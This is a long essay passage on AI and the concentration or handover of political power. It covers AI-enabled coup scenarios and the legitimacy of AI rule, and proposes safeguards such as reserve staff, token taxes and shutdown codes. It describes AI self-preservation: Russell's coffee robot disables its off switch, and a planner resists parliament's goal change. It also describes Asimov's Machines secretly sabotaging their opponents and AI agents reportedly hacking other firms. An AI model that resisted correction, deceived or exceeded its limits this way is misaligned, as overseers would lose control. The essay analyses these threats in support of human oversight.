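Someone could also concentrate power by seizing it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wanted to overthrow a government has needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse. A leader with AI soldiers and officials would not need those helpers. The leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. An executive at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks and design weapons.

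In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that a large, fast AI workforce might get round them. The Robodebt scheme moved faster than the courts could respond, even though it used only simple arithmetic.

Unlike the drift towards rich owners, a coup requires somebody to break the rules. That gives people a culprit to resist, but perhaps only days to do it. Davidson finds coups more worrying because they would concentrate power further. The two could also happen in sequence. A government might automate its police force to save money, and ten years later there might be no officers left to refuse a president's illegal order. The third premise could therefore matter even to someone who rejects nearly everything else in the case for gradual disempowerment.

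### Evidence that would separate the accounts

| Account | Who has power at the end | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | No human in particular | Presidents and major shareholders try to change course and fail, although each AI system follows its instructions |
| Concentration through ownership (Davidson, Carvalho) | A small group of owners and officials | Most people lose influence, but the richest still get what they ask for |
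| AI-enabled coup (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) | One leader or a small group | An identifiable person breaks the law and AI systems help |

For ordinary citizens, the first two accounts would look much the same for years. Wages would shrink as a share of output, protests and strikes would achieve less, and more people would live on payments they could not replace with other income. But if heads of government and company boards could still order a costly change to an AI system and see it carried out, that would support Davidson's account. Kulveit's would be better supported if they withdrew the order a month later because nothing worked without the old system.

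They also disagree about how much warning people would get. Davidson expects gradual disempowerment to be visible as it happens, so people could study it and respond with the help of better AI. He would rather spend effort now on coups and takeover, which might leave no time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look like prosperity, with high growth and good public services, which would give most voters little reason to respond.

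## Whether rule by an AI that governed well would still be a loss

Suppose the early prosperity that Kulveit and colleagues describe never ended, because the AI was aligned and very good at governing. Isaac Asimov imagined such a world in *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*. Four computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and war and famine have ended. Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, a Mexican canal falls two months behind schedule, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. When Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks the Machines why, they answer that the matter admits of no explanation.

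Byerley suspects sabotage, since several of the managers involved belong to a movement against the Machines. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, works out that the Machines caused the trouble themselves. They foresaw that these managers would ignore their advice, and let things go wrong just enough for the managers to lose their influence. The Machines must not allow humanity to come to harm, and they have concluded that it would be harmed without them.

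Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces and wars that it didn't understand. The recovery of the ozone layer suggests that Calvin exaggerates. A defender of the Machines could also drop the secret demotions from the story, since an honest AI might leave its opponents alone. But no movement against the Machines could succeed, however many people joined it, and that is harder to remove from the story. People also don't know where the Machines are taking humanity. Calvin thinks it could be towards farming villages or giant cities, and that the Machines keep quiet about it to spare people's pride.

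### The case for handing over

Supporters of a handover mostly argue from life-and-death decisions. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, they argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Their usual example is the self-driving car. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads every year. If AI drivers could prevent half of those deaths, insisting on human drivers would lead to about 600,000 avoidable deaths a year, and anyone who values human control would have to explain why it justifies them.

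The example only partly carries over to government. Everyone counts a road death as a loss, so people can agree on what makes a better driver. They agree much less on what makes a better budget, because that depends on choices such as how much to care about people who will be alive in 50 years.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that human rulers are so selfish and incompetent that it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand over control to an aligned AI. On this view, who makes decisions matters much less than whether the decisions are good for people or are what people would have wanted. Davidson compares keeping humans in charge to letting a 10-year-old make big decisions, and suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests.

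Parents overrule 10-year-olds, but they expect to stop when the child grows up. A child who never grew up would be in a different position. So would an adult with poor judgement, since most societies let such adults vote, marry and waste money. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, relies on this point about adults in a lecture published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). A citizen doesn't lose standing because a neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that.

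Some people defend a handover without assuming that the AI shares human goals. One critic of Kulveit and colleagues also compares humanity to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, but finds the comparison reassuring. Like the aristocrats, humans could lose their influence and still live well, in their case by trading with AI systems. If those systems turned out to be sentient, their interests would count too, and from an impartial point of view a flourishing AI civilisation might be worth having even if humans mattered little in it.

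Other participants in that discussion asked what people would have to trade once machines did everything better. The critic answered that people could live on property protected by law, as retired people already do. Every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, and most live safely. But the rest of society consists of people who need the same protection, and chimpanzees could never have passed a law to keep humans out of their forests. People's share of property might also shrink slowly. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI systems own 1%, all of it earns 10% a year, people spend half their returns on living expenses, and the AI systems reinvest everything. After 99 years the AI systems would own more than the people. An impartial observer might not mind, but only if the AI systems were conscious and able to benefit, and nobody yet knows whether they would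 be.

In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether control is good. He points out that self-control is a virtue, while complete control over another person is wrong. The more a robot resembles a human being, the worse it looks, at least symbolically, to want complete control over it. This is a good reason to be uneasy about owning humanlike machines, and it recalls Wiener's slaveholder, but it is a much weaker reason to accept being governed by them. People can give up ruling others without agreeing to be ruled, and a society that governs itself exercises something close to the self-control that Nyholm calls a virtue.

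### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans reject the idea of a world run by AI. In *Building an unpopular world*, the biotech writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. It found that 68% want humans to make all major decisions, 67% have a negative view of an AI-run future, and 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 62% of Americans, including 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, saw a high risk that the growth of AI would cause people to lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

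Unlike those two polls, a survey by IE University in Spain asked people to compare AI with the politicians they have. The survey, published in May 2021, asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. In Europe 51% were in favour, with support ranging from 66% in Spain to less than a third in Britain. In China 75% were in favour, while 60% of Americans were against. Two years earlier, the university had surveyed about 2,500 Europeans and found that 25% liked the idea of an AI making important decisions about running their country.

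European support probably didn't double in two years. The later question involved replacing only a minority of members of parliament, and many people would welcome fewer politicians whatever filled the seats. Wording also matters in ordinary polls about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a neutral answer when they can, as 37% did in a Pew survey in which only 9% were more excited than concerned. Even within the Blue Rose poll, the share of respondents who rejected AI rule ranged from 59% to 68%, depending on the question. The results are compatible with people disliking their politicians but not wanting to get rid of them all.

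If a government needs the consent of the people it rules, it needs that consent before it takes over. Supporters of a handover can answer that people will change their minds once they have seen AI govern well, as many did about lifts without operators. That may be true, but expecting people to consent later does not meet the requirement.

### Three arguments against a kind ruler

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that good decisions are not enough for legitimacy, the right to rule. Algocracy means rule by algorithm. Danaher borrowed the structure of the argument from David Estlund, who had asked whether experts should govern because they know more. Estlund's reply to such an expert was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher's own argument is short:

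1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in making it and can understand it.
2. Reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even good ones.

Davidson would presumably reject the first premise, as would philosophers such as Richard Arneson, who hold that governments earn the right to rule by their results. If results are all that matters, the AI that governs best has the best claim to govern. But people disagree about which results are best, and a procedure in which they all take part can settle this without first assuming that one side is right.

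The first premise also seems to imply that governments most people accept are illegitimate. Few voters could explain how their central bank sets interest rates, and none take part in the decision. A defender of Danaher's argument can say that indirect participation is enough, because voters elect a parliament that can change the bank's instructions or replace its governor. That is plausible, but it means an AI could legitimately do a great deal of governing as long as people could still instruct and replace it. Danaher considered ways to make algorithms easier to follow, but doubted they would work without sacrificing other things people value. An AI that can explain its decisions in plain language makes the second premise weaker than it was in 2016.

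In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever somebody else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that power goes unused. A slave with a kind master may never be given an order or beaten, but still has to stay in the master's favour and could lose everything if the master's mood changed. Pettit calls freedom from such power non-domination. A superintelligence that ran the state could interfere with anyone at will, so on this account its subjects would be unfree however well it treated them and however well they understood it.

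The essay *The Solved World* applies a similar thought to an AI that leaves some decisions to people because it knows that making them is good for us. It calls these areas of freedom "enclosures", however large and comfortable they are, because the AI would have decided where they end.

Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit, responds with the example of a gentle giant who lives in the hills near a village. The giant is strong enough to enslave everyone in it but has no wish to, and keeps to himself. Kramer thinks his presence hardly reduces the villagers' freedom, because the chance of interference is what limits freedom, and here that chance is tiny. If he is right, people would lose little freedom under an AI that was certain to stay kind, and the question is whether they could be sure it would. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency*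 (2026) reports Teslo's concern that people who had surrendered oversight could not know whether the AI was still using its power in their interests. Unlike the giant, an AI that governs would also be part of everyone's daily life, and people might change what they said and did to please it.

An older argument is that people lose something by not governing themselves, even if nobody dominates them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill thought that rule by a perfectly good despot would mean one man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He expected that such people would have no reason to think about public questions and would stop caring about them. This is partly a prediction and could be wrong. People with more leisure might argue about politics more than ever, although they would know that their arguments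 had no effect.

Ball's case doesn't rely on passivity. People would be like passengers in a very nice car, with no control over its route. Ball thinks their claim to steer comes more from having built the civilisation the car is driving through than from their intelligence. This avoids a weakness in arguments such as Palfrey's (2026). *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* argues that democratic questions must stay with people because AI is good at recognising patterns but cannot decide which questions are worth asking. Ball expects claims like this to fail as AI solves problems that have defeated people for centuries, and considers them a form of denial. But an appeal to the past also has a weakness, since aristocrats could have made much the same argument about their estates, and having built something doesn't always give people the right to run it badly.

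Manuel Quezon, later president of the Philippines, said under American rule that he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. He added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own, which makes his preference much easier to understand. People who govern themselves have a way to improve a bad government, so the value of self-government is hard to separate from its results.

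### An AI that explains itself, can be dismissed, or rules for ever

These arguments are strongest against a ruler that is both silent and permanent, like Asimov's Machines. People who favour a handover often have something milder in mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, lists five versions of a handover, including "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". The table applies each argument to three arrangements that are milder or more democratic than Asimov's.

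| | An AI that explains itself | An AI that citizens can vote out | An AI that citizens chose once and for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (Danaher) | People understand decisions but take no part in them | Largely satisfied | Satisfied for those who voted, not for their children |
| Non-domination (Pettit) | Still fails | Satisfied, if the AI cannot evade the vote | Fails from the day after the vote |
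| Self-government (Mill, Ball) | Still fails | Satisfied in part, since people choose the ruler but not the policies | People govern themselves once and then stop |

An AI proposing to close a small town's hospital might explain that the hospital treats too few patients for its surgeons to stay in practice, and answer every question at a public meeting. The residents would get a better explanation than most governments now provide. If they pointed out something the AI had missed, it might change the plan, but the AI would decide whether their objection was valid. A superintelligence could probably also give a convincing explanation for a bad decision, so the residents' agreement would be weak evidence that closing the hospital was right.

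The right to dismiss the AI meets most of the objections, provided that people could actually use it. If the AI won every election with 90% of the vote, its citizens might look as passive as Mill feared, but a power to dismiss a government can be real even when it goes unused. In Botswana, one party governed from independence in 1966 until 2024, when voters removed it and it left office peacefully. The main remaining worry is that the AI could shape opinion before each election, as human governments try to do with less skill, so well that people could learn nothing from the result.

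In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI that did only this would leave people to run their own schools, hospitals and budgets, which would meet most of Mill's and Ball's concerns. Pettit could still object that the AI might extend its powers whenever it liked. The AI resembles Kramer's gentle giant, except that it also polices people, and how much someone minds it is a good test of whether they agree with Pettit or Kramer.

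The "God" version of AI rule, an idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, is the hardest case for supporters of democracy if people choose it freely. According to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander seems to favour building a godlike AI and, once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned, asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit". If a large majority voted for this after years of debate, making that choice would itself be an act of self-government. Mill argued against a similar choice by individuals in *On Liberty* (1859), saying that nobody can use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because that would defeat the reason for leaving them free. A whole population that gave up its freedom would also be deciding for people not yet born.

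Voters change their minds, and new voters disagree with old ones. In 1975, 67% of British voters chose to stay in the European Community. In 2016, 52% chose to leave its successor, the European Union, and nobody under 59 had been old enough to vote in the first referendum. Some constitutions try to bind later generations. Germany's, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or human dignity. But that rule protects later Germans' ability to decide things for themselves, whereas choosing a permanent ruler would remove it.

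Someone who cares only about results also has a reason to avoid the permanent choice. Suppose good rule by an AI is worth 100 and bad rule costs 1,000. If citizens can dismiss the AI, good rule is worth only 95, because they will sometimes dismiss a good ruler foolishly, but bad rule costs only 50, because they will soon end it. If p is the probability that the AI is aligned, choosing it for ever is better only when

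100p − 1,000(1 − p) > 95p − 50(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 950/955, or about 99.5%. People who were 95% sure would expect 45 from the permanent choice and about 88 from the other. The numbers are invented, but the permanent choice gains little when the AI is good and loses a great deal when it isn't, so it takes near certainty to justify it. Davidson's case for trusting an aligned AI with decisions is therefore much stronger than the case for giving up the power to take them back.

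### The dispute of late 2026

In November 2026, the companies building the most capable AI argued publicly about these questions. Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, described a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. This person didn't prefer that outcome, but saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo found such views common, and asked what democracy would mean in that world and where most of humanity would get to consent.

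Ball noticed the same resignation. The "silent consensus" of the lecture's title is the belief that humans will inevitably lose their leading role, or at least that nobody can describe a convincing alternative. Some who hold this belief welcome the prospect and others hate it. Someone who thinks a handover is unavoidable doesn't need to show that it would be good, so the philosophical objections above don't address that view.

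Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, wrote later that month that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and that the technology should give all humans more agency. He was responding to a breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams also quotes a critic, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who noted that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta's work or named any other alternative. Sam Altman of OpenAI likewise said that people should have agency over the future. Elon Musk repeated an old prediction that humans will be like pet Labradors.

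Many readers took these remarks as aimed at Anthropic. Mills reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some of its employees agreed humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning over life-critical decisions to AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he said the same applies "word for word" to government by AI. His position is close to Estlund's argument against rule by experts.

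Williams (2026) doubts Dario Amodei's disavowal of a handover to AI, arguing in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for one is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei called some of his rivals' talk about human agency "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they keep releasing products that automate more and more work. All of these companies compete for customers and political favour, so their statements are poor evidence of what any of them would do.

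Amodei more usefully distinguishes an AI that governs from one that carries out a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. This distinction is clear at the extremes but hard to apply inside a ministry. Assessing one benefit claim is a task, but assessing several million is much of what a welfare ministry does. Marshall calls the dispute a debate about human sovereignty, meaning who has the final say. An AI could take on every task in the ministry without anyone deciding to give it the final say.

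Mowshowitz opposes a handover but thinks his fellow opponents have no plan. He thinks every proposal for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI would either lead to something worse or soon fail, and the only real alternative he knows is not to build it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants humans to keep control, hopes that AI systems people can trust will monitor the others and stay ahead of them. According to Mowshowitz, even that would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

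## What would make a handover permanent, and the measures proposed against it

Giving power to an AI permanently requires near certainty that it is aligned, which is much more confidence than is needed if people can later dismiss it. It therefore matters that, according to the fourth premise, a government mostly couldn't take decisions back. Klarna was able to hire customer-service staff again because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. A state might be unable to reverse course because nobody left could do the work, its citizens had lost the leverage to demand a change, rival states were not going back, or the AI resisted. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be effectively irreversible and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, though they believe people can still intervene now.

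A measure that works against one of these obstacles can be useless against another. For example, ensuring that an AI shuts down on command doesn't help a ministry that can't pay pensions without it.

### Nobody left to do the work

Suppose a welfare ministry would need 10,000 clerks to manage without its AI, and one experienced clerk can train five new ones in two years. The time the ministry would need to rebuild its staff depends on how many experienced clerks it kept.

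| Clerks kept | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 100 | 600 | 3,600 | Enough | Enough |
| 10 | 60 | 360 | 2,160 | Enough |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each tenfold cut in the reserve adds only two years to the time needed to rebuild the workforce, as long as at least one clerk remains. Keeping 100 clerks as insurance would cost only 1% of the old wage bill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in about 2006 and started again in 2015, partly because it feared that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. Merchant navies had never stopped teaching the skill, so there were still people to learn it from.

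Pensioners can't wait six years, so the ministry would also need a crude emergency plan, such as paying each person what they received last month. That requires a copy of the payment records that staff can read without the AI, and a yearly drill to check that the plan works.

The reserve clerks can be worse than the AI as long as they keep the service tolerable. But as the AI improves, going back to the clerks means accepting more additional errors, and voters may refuse. A reserve works better for administration than for planning. If an AI had reorganised a country's hospitals and supply chains in ways that only it could coordinate, no number of human planners could take over. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring that AI systems or their outputs be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science by themselves. The government would then have to reject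 some better plans because they are too complicated.

Another safeguard is to let an AI's powers expire on a fixed date unless parliament renews them. In a parliament with two chambers, repealing a permanent power usually takes a majority in both, whereas either chamber can end an expiring power by refusing to renew it. Such clauses have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the FBI wide powers to demand business records and set them to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept extending them, and they lapsed only in March 2020. By then the FBI had other ways to get many of the same records, so the country could do without the powers. An expiry date on an AI's powers therefore needs a reserve of clerks who can do the work without the AI. If a ministry had no clerks, parliament would have to choose between renewing the AI's powers and stopping pension payments,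 and it would renew every time.

Parliament also has to know how well the AI is doing, and independent surveys can help no matter how intelligent the AI is. At $50 an interview, asking 10,000 people whether they have work would cost $500,000. To distort the answers, an AI would have to influence people all over the country, which is harder than changing a number in its own database. Surveys are much less useful for judging a plan, because people can say whether they have a job but not whether a different plan would have given them a better one.

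### Citizens without leverage

If a state no longer depends on its people, they may have nothing to bargain with when they want decisions back. As a first step, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how far this has gone by tracking AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

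Some of these figures could mislead. For example, a one-page law saying the AI shall decide every case fairly would score very well for simplicity. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure how far democratic procedures still influence outcomes, which is closer to what matters. Political scientists already count how many election promises governments keep, but parties that promised only what the AI recommended would keep nearly all of their promises. A better test would count only the promises the AI had advised against.

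Measurement doesn't give anyone leverage, so Kulveit and colleagues would also restrict what AI systems may own and tax AI revenue to support human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A bank has little reason to fight a rule that costs it 10,000 dollars a year, but it could justify spending heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to avoid one that costs 100 million. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, though they doubt that giving people more votes is enough, because a direct democracy, for example, might be more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture.

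The most detailed tax proposal is in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. A 10% token tax would give the government 10 cents of every dollar billed. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would audit the model with access to its inner workings. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, wherever the model runs, so a country whose workers had lost their jobs to a foreign company's AI could still tax its use.

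To show why governments might need the money, Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 42% of national income when workers receive 53% of it, but 9.5% when they receive 10%.

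A token tax could fill some of that gap but would do less for people's leverage. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. Somebody who chats with an AI at home would therefore pay the tax, but a firm that replaced its clerks with AI might not, even though replacing clerks is what weakens people's position. The tax is also a percentage of the price, so if tokens became ten times cheaper, people would have to use ten times as many to keep revenue constant.

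The tax would also give the state an income much like oil money. Irwin and colleagues use oil states as a warning, and conclude that governments must pass the tax before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. But a later government could still spend the money on something else. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the payment because the state was short of money, and the state supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount. The legislature has still mostly paid less than the old formula would have given them, even though Alaskans can vote and the state still needs their work.

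Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that many problems of oversight would disappear if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates, which could keep up with the government's own systems. Unlike a reserve of clerks, delegates would become more useful as AI improves. A delegate could have told each Robodebt claimant at once that an income average did not prove they owed anything. But identifying a mistake does not ensure that it is corrected. Sandra Palmen understood what the Dutch tax authority was doing wrong, and her managers did not act on her memo. Delegates would therefore need powers too, such as a right to see the data behind a decision and to have the decision suspended until a court had ruled. People would also struggle to tell whether a delegate much more intelligent than they are was still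 acting in their interests, especially if it came from the company that supplied the government's AI.

### Rivals that do not go back

A government could have enough staff and public support to take decisions back from AI and still be afraid of its rivals. In the payoff table for two governments, each gets 2 once both have handed decisions over. If one takes them back alone, it gets 1 and its rival gets 5, so neither does, although both would get 4 if they took decisions back together.

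One participant in the online debate about gradual disempowerment imagined two teams, each with its own AI. Only one team insists that its people stay in charge, and only the team that is more powerful after a week survives. The participant predicted that the team without this requirement would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power. A critic asked why only one team should survive. Many countries have been weaker than their neighbours for generations without disappearing. This matters for whether a handover would be permanent, because a state that could accept being somewhat weaker could take its decisions back from AI without other states doing the same.

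Most current proposals would slow AI development but barely address the use of AI in government. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes a plan that Dario Amodei published in September 2026. Under the plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states while still restricting China's access to advanced chips. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

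In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation to go with this plan. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would limit how quickly AI can be used to build better AI. Regulators could also block models whose safeguards had fallen behind their abilities. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

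A company that needs 120 days to develop each generation of AI would complete six in two years. If it had to wait 90 days before starting each successor, it would complete three. The real effect would be smaller, because its staff and older models could keep working during the wait. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. On the same assumptions, a 14-day wait would still allow five generations in two years.

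The evaluators inside the companies could do much of their job even if the model were superintelligent, because they don't have to be cleverer than it to check whether the company follows its own safety procedures. Deciding whether the model is safe is much harder, and a waiting period gives people more time to decide without giving them a better method.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set an example on safety, which encourages its competitors to race too. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone much further than a pause, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban that held everywhere would prevent a handover to superintelligence.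 But Chin and colleagues argue that people can already lose some of their control to AI far below that level, and quite ordinary software could lead a ministry to dismiss its last clerk.

The accord that six technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 includes less than Amodei asks for. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The text sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

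Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also covers only American companies and does not restrain any government, so it gives a rival state no reason to hold back.

### An AI that resists correction

An AI with the wrong goal might prevent people from taking back control of decisions. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including their own survival and keeping their goals unchanged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated it in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot that fetches coffee. Even without a will to live, the robot has a reason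 to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. If the only risk of failure is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%.

The same reasoning applies to changing an AI's goal. Suppose an AI planner maximises economic growth, and a newly elected parliament prefers shorter working hours. The old plan scores 100 on growth, and parliament's plan scores 80. Because the planner measures only growth, it would score letting parliament change its goal as a loss of 20 points.

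This shows that most goals give an AI some reason to resist being switched off, but the reason may be weak. An AI whose task ends in five minutes has little to protect, and failed resistance could lead to the shutdown it was trying to avoid. An AI whose main goal was to follow instructions would have no reason to resist an instruction to stop. NDTV Profit reports that agents from several AI companies hacked into other firms in 2026, which is evidence that current AI can overstep its limits but not that it resists being switched off.

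Russell's preferred remedy is the one Brunnermeier suggests for finance, leaving the AI unsure of what people want. Suppose an AI thinks its new budget has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of costing them 10. If it goes ahead without asking, it expects 6 − 4 = 2. If it lets people block the budget, and they judge correctly 95% of the time, it expects

0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5

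So the AI has a good reason to leave the decision to people. But if it is 99% sure that the budget is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and leaving the decision to people is worth only 9.4, because they would sometimes block a good budget by mistake. The remedy therefore works less well as the AI becomes more confident and surpasses its overseers, which is when people would most need it.

Companies can also try to train AI to accept correction whatever its other goals. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and neither the organisation that runs a model nor its users can override this. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that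 a model should fail a task if finishing it would break a rule. A coffee robot that followed the code would not disable its off switch, even if that meant failing to bring the coffee.

The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the code also requires models to communicate in ways people can understand and forbids them to expand a task beyond what people have authorised. The second rule could stop a system that flags benefit claims from starting to settle them. But officials could authorise each extension themselves, one sensible step at a time, without the model ever breaking a rule.

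Microsoft hasn't trained any models on its "Humanist AI" code of conduct yet and plans to use a revised version from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* notes that, according to the code itself, written objectives alone can't ensure alignment and models may behave differently in new situations. A superintelligence running a government would face new situations all the time. Tests can provide some reassurance, but an AI that accepts shutdown in a thousand small tasks might not accept it while running a country.

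### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires people to oversee AI systems in uses that the act classifies as high-risk, such as deciding who receives public benefits, screening job applicants and helping judges interpret the law. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand what they can and can't do, stay aware of the temptation to rely on them too much, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them with a button or something similar.

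The article was due to apply to most of these uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

In government, the high-risk list mostly covers the administrator's job and leaves out compiling the unemployment figure and drafting a national budget. The act also exempts AI used only for military purposes, where rivalry puts the most pressure on governments to hand over decisions. The requirement that overseers understand the system could prevent a government from letting a superintelligence decide benefit claims. But Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so regulators could instead accept a much weaker understanding.

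Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a parliament can let an AI settle benefit claims alone.

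In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. Adding a person who nearly always follows the AI may therefore not satisfy the law. But Article 22 only covers decisions about individuals, so nobody could use it to challenge a national budget.

Governments can also weaken these protections while they still have a choice. The EU postponed Article 14 before it applied. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025 for most decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records.

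### Whether to wait

Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will see it happening and have better AI to help them respond. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he adds that if everyone were losing power, they would all have an enormous incentive to stop it.

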